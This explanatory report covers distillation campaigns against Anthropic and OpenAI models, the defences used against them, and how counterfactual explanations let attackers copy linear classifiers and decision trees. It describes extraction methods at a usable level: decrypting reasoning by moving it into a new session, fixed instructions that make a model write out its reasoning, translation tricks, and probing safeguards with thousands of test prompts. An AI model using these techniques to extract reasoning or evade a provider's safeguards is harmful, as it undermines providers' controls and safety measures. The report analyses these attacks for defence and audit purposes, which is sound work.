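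Anthropic first published figures in February 2026, counting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each over the whole period, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. They came from commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

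The campaigns that Anthropic reported in September were larger. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek and 3.4 million over 17 days in June and July to Zhipu. Google had earlier reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

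In the first week of July, attackers began copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation with an OpenAI model into another and asking the model to write it out in plain text. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign.

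The table shows five cases for which Anthropic or OpenAI gave the number of requests, the number of accounts and the period.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million a day | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu's pipeline for extracting reasoning, June | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
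| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 in 2 days | 4,000 | 2 |

A limit of 1,000 requests a day per account would have done little against these campaigns. Only Zhipu might have exceeded it. Anthropic attributed over 3 million requests to Zhipu in those ten days. If the same 273 accounts sent them all, each averaged about 1,100 a day, and Zhipu could have stayed under the limit by adding about 30 accounts. A limit low enough to stop the campaign against OpenAI would have made the service useless.

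Limits on a distiller's own queries can't stop it from buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought such transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries.

### How firmly the companies identified the attackers

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a company with high confidence. Its February attributions relied on internet addresses, details attached to the requests, the servers the attackers used and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to that company's public plans. These are reasonable grounds, but outsiders can't check the underlying records, which Anthropic holds.

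OpenAI describes the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation" and isn't sure that all of it was connected. It links only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, so it would be wrong to attribute all 15,000 suspicious users to Moonshot. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and declined to add details, citing security.

### Classifiers, charges and bans

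Both companies responded by looking for evidence beyond the number of queries from a single account. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models, to check requests for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. For example, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Other attempts involved asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language.

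The classifiers reportedly work in two stages and have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, meaning they wrongly block fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. A company that sends 50,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to 50 of them wrongly blocked. The false-positive rate doesn't measure how many attacks the classifiers miss, since a classifier that blocked nothing would have a rate of zero and miss every attack.

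When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that many blocked requests are innocent. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and the classifier catches every attempt but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other requests. About half of the requests it blocks would be innocent. A provider therefore needs more than one blocked request before it bans an account.

Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by any safeguard whose false-positive rate is below 0.1%. It also sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. These measures make it harder for attackers to learn from rejections, as Feng and colleagues did. According to Anthropic, one company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped most of them, and the company then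 used the successful techniques in a larger attack. Charging makes such searches more expensive, but 12,000 requests are cheap for a large developer, and attackers who use stolen cards don't pay. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that honest customers may also be charged for wrongly blocked requests.

Bans work better when they are fast and cover whole networks. Anthropic found in February that proxy services replaced each banned account with a new one. When it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. At Alibaba's peak rate of 860 requests a day, an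 account that lasted two hours would send about 72. Collecting 151 million exchanges that way would take about 2 million accounts, although attackers could send requests faster.

新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI also bans entire networks of accounts, removing between several thousand and several tens of thousands of accounts a week. Accounts can be linked by shared payment methods and synchronised requests, which Anthropic found in DeepSeek's case. Looking for these links avoids the weakness of detectors that examine one account at a time, and it can work even when the questions look natural.

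Anthropic may also require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, which makes rate limits and rising charges more effective. But they discourage honest customers who want to start quickly or stay anonymous. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and must weigh preventing it against keeping their products easy to access.

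Refusing distillers also costs money, because they are often paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away requests totaling trillions of tokens and gave up what it called meaningful revenue. A provider with weaker finances might choose to monitor for distillation less carefully.

### Sharing signals between companies

Strong defences at one company can send attackers to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's model. Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

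Companies therefore have a reason to share what they find. Anthropic gives technical indicators of attacks to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes an arrangement for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share information about preventing distillation. OpenAI also told the Frontier Model Forum about the July attack, because other companies' models had the same vulnerability. Moonshot and DeepSeek used a very similar method on Claude, starting a new session and having the model turn its stored reasoning back into text.

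Sharing helps most with things that attackers reuse, such as a proxy service's payment cards or a prompt template. It helps less if attackers can easily replace them.

### What a hundredfold reduction measures

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before, a fall of 90% to 99%. This estimate covers hidden reasoning but not final answers or summaries, which distillers can also use.

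The count would also miss any distillers who have found a method that Anthropic doesn't recognise, which would make the fall look larger than it is. The tenfold gap between the two ends of the range shows how uncertain the estimate is. Still, a large reduction is plausible, because the classifiers, bans and checks on encrypted reasoning all target the bulk collection that Anthropic observed.

### How much the copying explains

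In a joint advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of Chinese AI companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). In February, Anthropic made the weaker claim that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

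There are reasons to doubt the stronger version. According to DeepSeek's account of R1, published in *Nature* in 2025, its predecessor R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without example traces to imitate. R1's main round of imitation training used about 800,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026 would be a small addition to a collection of that size. A large number of exchanges also doesn't guarantee a large improvement, since Interconnects describes cases in which student models got worse.

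The figures from September weaken the argument from small numbers. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the size of R1's collection. But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training systems, and most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning up text Zhipu had already collected. Using Claude as a programmer or editor may speed up a company's research, but it is different from copying Claude's abilities.

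The American companies also have a political interest in the answer. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that building this case might be one reason for the timing of Anthropic's February disclosure. That doesn't make the request counts wrong, but they don't measure how good the Chinese models would have been without those requests.

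Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the data probably helped. Measuring how much would require training the same model with and without the copied exchanges, and only the accused companies have the models and data to do that.

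## What explanations and audits need to see

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what would have to change for the bank to approve the loan. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, such as "you would have been approved with $4,000 less debt". This tells the applicant what to do next, but it also shows an attacker where the decision boundary is, which the attacker would otherwise have to search for.

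A single counterfactual can reveal the decision rule of the logistic regression with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, which an attacker could also recover from its exact scores. At (1, 1) the model's logit is 1.5, so it outputs "yes". If the provider measures change by straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual is (0.4, 1.3), where the logit is zero. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the difference between the two points, (−0.6, 0.3), is proportional to the weights. Using (2, −1) as the weights, the attacker can solve 2 × 0.4 − 1.3 + b = 0 to find that the bias b is 0.5. The "yes" at (1, 1) shows which side of the boundary gets that output. The attacker then knows the weights and bias up to scale, and one exact probability would supply the scale as well.

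*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual is enough to find the boundary of any linear classifier, however many features it has, if the distance measure is smooth. This doesn't violate the counting bound, because a counterfactual for a classifier with 1,000 features is a list of 1,000 numbers. At 53 bits each, they can carry 53,000 bits, more than the 20,020 bits in the loan classifier's parameters.

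Counterfactuals also help attackers with other aims. A counterfactual is the closest adversarial example to the original input, which evasion attacks may use thousands of queries to look for. A label-only membership inference attack has to measure the distance between the two. *Explanations Leak* (2026) finds that counterfactuals make membership inference with shadow models highly effective. Some tools choose their counterfactuals from real records, so an explanation may contain another customer's data.

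### Changing the distance or adding a margin

The provider can reduce the leak by instead measuring distance by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the features. The smallest change that turns (1, 1) into a "no" then alters only the feature with the largest weight, giving (0.25, 1). The attacker learns one point on the boundary and which feature matters most, but not the ratio between the weights. A second counterfactual, from (0, 0), gives the attacker another point, (−0.25, 0), and the line through the two points is the boundary.

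For p features, Otto and colleagues' method needs p + 1 counterfactuals of this kind. The table compares the options for the loan classifier, assuming the attacker can submit any numbers.

| What the provider returns | Queries needed for 1,000 features |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 |
| Counterfactual, sum of the changes | 1,001 |
| Exact probability | 1,001 |
| Label only | about 20,000 |

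An explanation that changes one feature is also easier for an applicant to follow than one that slightly changes 1,000, so the safer explanation may be the more helpful one.

An applicant who only just reaches the boundary may fall short again if their circumstances change a little. Some researchers propose "robust" counterfactuals, which lie far enough past the boundary that small changes don't reverse the decision. With a margin of 0.22, the robust counterfactual for (1, 1) is about (0.2, 1.4). The difference between the two points is still parallel to the weights, so an attacker who knows the margin can move back that distance along the same line to reach the boundary.

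Otto and colleagues count one ordinary query alongside each robust counterfactual, because the attacker needs to know the original decision. They conclude that robust counterfactuals add a layer of privacy. But a bank that explains a decision also states it, so the attacker learns it anyway. Hiding the margin wouldn't help much either. The attacker can ask for the robust counterfactual of (0.2, 1.4), which is about (0.6, 1.2). The midpoint between the two, (0.4, 1.3), lies on the boundary.

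Someone who can't choose the inputs, such as a person collecting other applicants' letters, still learns more than the decisions in those letters. A linear classifier's total changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so if one applicant gets "no" and another gets "yes", every point further along the line from the first through the second must also get "yes". Otto and colleagues give an efficient way to work out every such conclusion from a set of letters.

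Their proofs assume that the provider always finds the exact nearest counterfactual and that every feature can take any value, but real applications contain yes/no fields and facts that can't change, such as age. However, Otto and colleagues point out that banking rules on transparency favour simple linear models. The businesses that most often have to explain their decisions may therefore use the models that explanations expose most.

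### Copying decision trees

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how an attacker can use counterfactuals to copy decision trees exactly. The attacker submits an input and gets back a counterfactual, which is the nearest input with a different label within a range the attacker chooses. Suppose a tree uses income and debts, each between $0 and $100,000. The attacker starts at the centre, with $50,000 for both, and gets "approve". The nearest declined application has an income of $40,000, so the tree must test income at $40,000. With labels alone, finding that threshold would take about a dozen queries.

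The attacker splits the box at $40,000 and repeats the process in each half. If a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same label, and that part of the copy is finished. The attacker therefore knows when the copy is complete, whereas someone who trains a surrogate can only estimate how closely it matches the original model.

In tests on trees trained on census and criminal-justice data, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which didn't use counterfactuals. It also made exact copies of random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, but those tests used a data set with only five features. The worst-case number of queries grows quickly with the number of features. A tree with ten thresholds on each of five features can divide the inputs into 161,051 boxes, and the attack might have to visit all of them.

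*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployed explanation services rarely return what the attacker requests, which is the nearest counterfactual within a box that the customer specifies. A service that lets applicants mark some facts as fixed and set limits on others would come closer to this.

Returning approximate counterfactuals stops the exact attack but may help cruder ones. Khouna and colleagues tested two earlier attacks that train surrogates on counterfactuals, and both did better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones. They attribute this to the fact that approximate counterfactuals are more varied and don't always lie next to the boundary.

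### Explanations that reveal less

Other explanations show how much each feature contributed to a decision, and how much they leak depends on what the numbers represent. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and concludes that no type of explanation is unsafe in every case. Gradients, which show how fast the output changes with each feature, are among the most revealing. For a linear model, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. In a 2019 experiment the paper describes, a copy of an image classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

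LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, measure how much each feature influenced a particular decision. An earlier attack called Autolycus ranked features by this influence to decide which to change in its next query, and it worked well. Magara and colleagues tested whether the rankings were the reason and found that choosing features at random worked about as well across six data sets and five types of model.

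LIME also returned bin edges, which did help the attacker. It sorts each numerical feature into bins and names the bin an applicant falls into, such as an income between $30,000 and $45,000. Using the bin edges to choose new inputs improved the copies' agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the edges divide the explainer's background data into quarters, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. Magara and colleagues' own attack did this without requesting any explanations. On models with numerical features, it beat Autolycus by 7.0 points even when Autolycus had the bin edges.

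A bank could therefore tell applicants which factors counted most without giving this kind of attacker much help. But the attacker in these tests also received full probabilities and knew what type of model to train, so an explanation could add less. A ranking of factors might be more useful to an attacker who sees only labels.

Turning off explanations doesn't always remove the risk. Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who train a surrogate model and generate explanations from it, and others who obtain an explanation the service wrote for someone else. A query limit wouldn't stop someone who steals a customer's report and uses it to infer the private facts it was based on.

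### Legal duties to explain

A bank in the European Union can't just stop explaining its decisions, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about someone refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company must explain, in understandable terms, how it used the person's data. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual, but handing over a complex formula is not enough.

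The court also ruled that to withhold information as a trade secret, a company must show it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The company therefore can't decide on its own to withhold an explanation of its model.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, when a decision that relies on them has legal or similarly serious effects. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a person makes the final decision using the system's output.

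The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now in force, moved the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that the duty has no practical effect until 2 December 2027, while an applicant could argue that it already applies because Article 86 is outside the postponed sections.

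Both laws require a bank to explain its decisions about real people, not its answers to thousands of invented applications. This limits how many explanations an attacker can collect. The limit is useless if a single straight-line counterfactual reveals a linear model, but it does protect the model if the bank names the main factors or describes a change to one feature.

### What customers lose

Probabilities are useful to customers when they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 turn out as predicted. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $10,000 when the borrower doesn't. Lending pays only if the chance of repayment is above 10/11, or about 91%. A label that switches at 50% is no use for this decision. A score rounded to 0.9 isn't enough either, because the unrounded score could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. An auditor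 who sees only labels can measure how often the model is right, but can't check whether its probabilities are calibrated.

Scores also help customers check that a provider hasn't quietly replaced a model with a cheaper one. In the language model with four tokens, the logit for "water" always equals the sum of those for "tea" and "milk". If the provider changes the last layer, new outputs will usually break this rule. Finlayson and colleagues proposed using such patterns to identify a model and detect updates. This check relies on the same leaked information as the attack on the last layer, so a provider that removes log probabilities stops both.

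A customer who sees only text has to compare many answers to detect a change in the model. Suppose the old model answered "yes" to a question 50% of the time and the new one does so 55% of the time. The customer needs about 1,600 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. A provider that suspects distillation might mistake these repeated questions for an attack.

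Hidden reasoning causes a different problem for people who run AI agents. A customer can still log the commands an agent issues and the files it changes, but may not learn why it took those actions. O'Shei acknowledges that a reasoning trace isn't always reliable, but an early sign of trouble in it may let someone stop an agent before it does something destructive. A summary may leave out that sign. According to O'Shei, OpenAI also checks for leaked reasoning in the text that its models pass to outside tools. This blocks one way for distillers to obtain the reasoning, but it may also affect developers who ask an agent to log its reasons.

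Anthropic defends encryption by arguing that models distilled from Claude may lack its safeguards. The company also restricts moving sessions from its more advanced models to weaker ones with fewer safeguards. These are stronger reasons for keeping traces from the public than from an auditor whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

### Fuller access for a few

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than query access. An auditor who can only send queries may miss rare failures. With the model's weights and gradients, the auditor can search for those failures more efficiently, study the model's internal workings and test how further training changes its behaviour. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and internal test results, because some problems arise from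 how a company builds and uses a model.

An auditor with such access would already have what most of the attacks in the earlier sections are meant to obtain. Casper and colleagues therefore propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. An auditor might run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

These safeguards protect the company, but they also limit what outsiders can check. Other researchers can't repeat the auditor's tests without the same access, so readers have to trust the auditor's report. Such arrangements also do little to help customers check a particular decision or detect a swapped model.

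### Audits that ask about one property

An auditor may be able to answer a narrow question without learning much about the rest of the model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) apply this idea to discrimination audits, which New York City already requires for some automated decisions. They measure whether a model approves people from different groups at different rates.

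The auditor submits a pair of applicants, one from each group. The bank returns the first decision minus the second, counting "approve" as 1 and "decline" as 0. An answer of 0 means both applicants got the same decision, but the auditor can't tell which. If the auditor draws the pairs at random from the two groups, the average answer approaches the difference between the approval rates, which is 0.15 if the bank approves 70% of the first group and 55% of the second. The auditor can also compare the answers across incomes or ages to see where the gap is largest.

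Ajarra and Basu measure an audit's leakage by how many candidate models the answers rule out. If the auditor starts with 1,000 equally likely candidates and 20 still fit the answers, the audit has leaked log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits. In their experiments, the probes estimated unfairness accurately while leaving many candidates possible, and they leaked less than an audit that reconstructed the model.

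The reduction in information per answer can be small, however. If the bank approves half of each group, two separate decisions for a random pair carry 2 bits, and their difference carries 1.5. An answer of 1 means the bank approved the first applicant and declined the second, and −1 means the reverse, so either answer reveals both decisions. At these approval rates, half of all random pairs produce one of these two answers. Part of Ajarra and Basu's comparison counts only the decisions the auditor sees directly and misses the ones the auditor can infer.

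An attacker who can choose the pairs learns more. Once an answer of 1 has identified an approved applicant, the attacker can pair that person with members of the other group one at a time. Each answer then reveals the new applicant's decision, so the probe works as an ordinary label-only oracle. Ajarra and Basu's rules prevent this by fixing the method of drawing pairs before the audit begins, but only if the bank or a trusted third party enforces them, for instance by drawing the pairs itself.

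They also prove that finding a small set of probes that would identify the model is NP-complete. This protects the model less than it might seem, because an attacker can avoid the hard problem by using more probes than necessary or settling for a rough copy.

A bank that controls the answers might also lie to hide discrimination. To counter this, Ajarra and Basu replace each probe with several similar pairs and take the most common answer. This works if fewer than half the answers are false or unrepresentative, and the number of repeats grows with 1/(1 − 2β)², where β is the share of bad answers. The same formula applies to attackers when a provider flips labels at random. In one test on criminal-justice data, where the adversary could corrupt answers with a probability of 40%, the error in the fairness estimate rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. However, the extra probes also give a dishonest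 auditor more answers to learn from.
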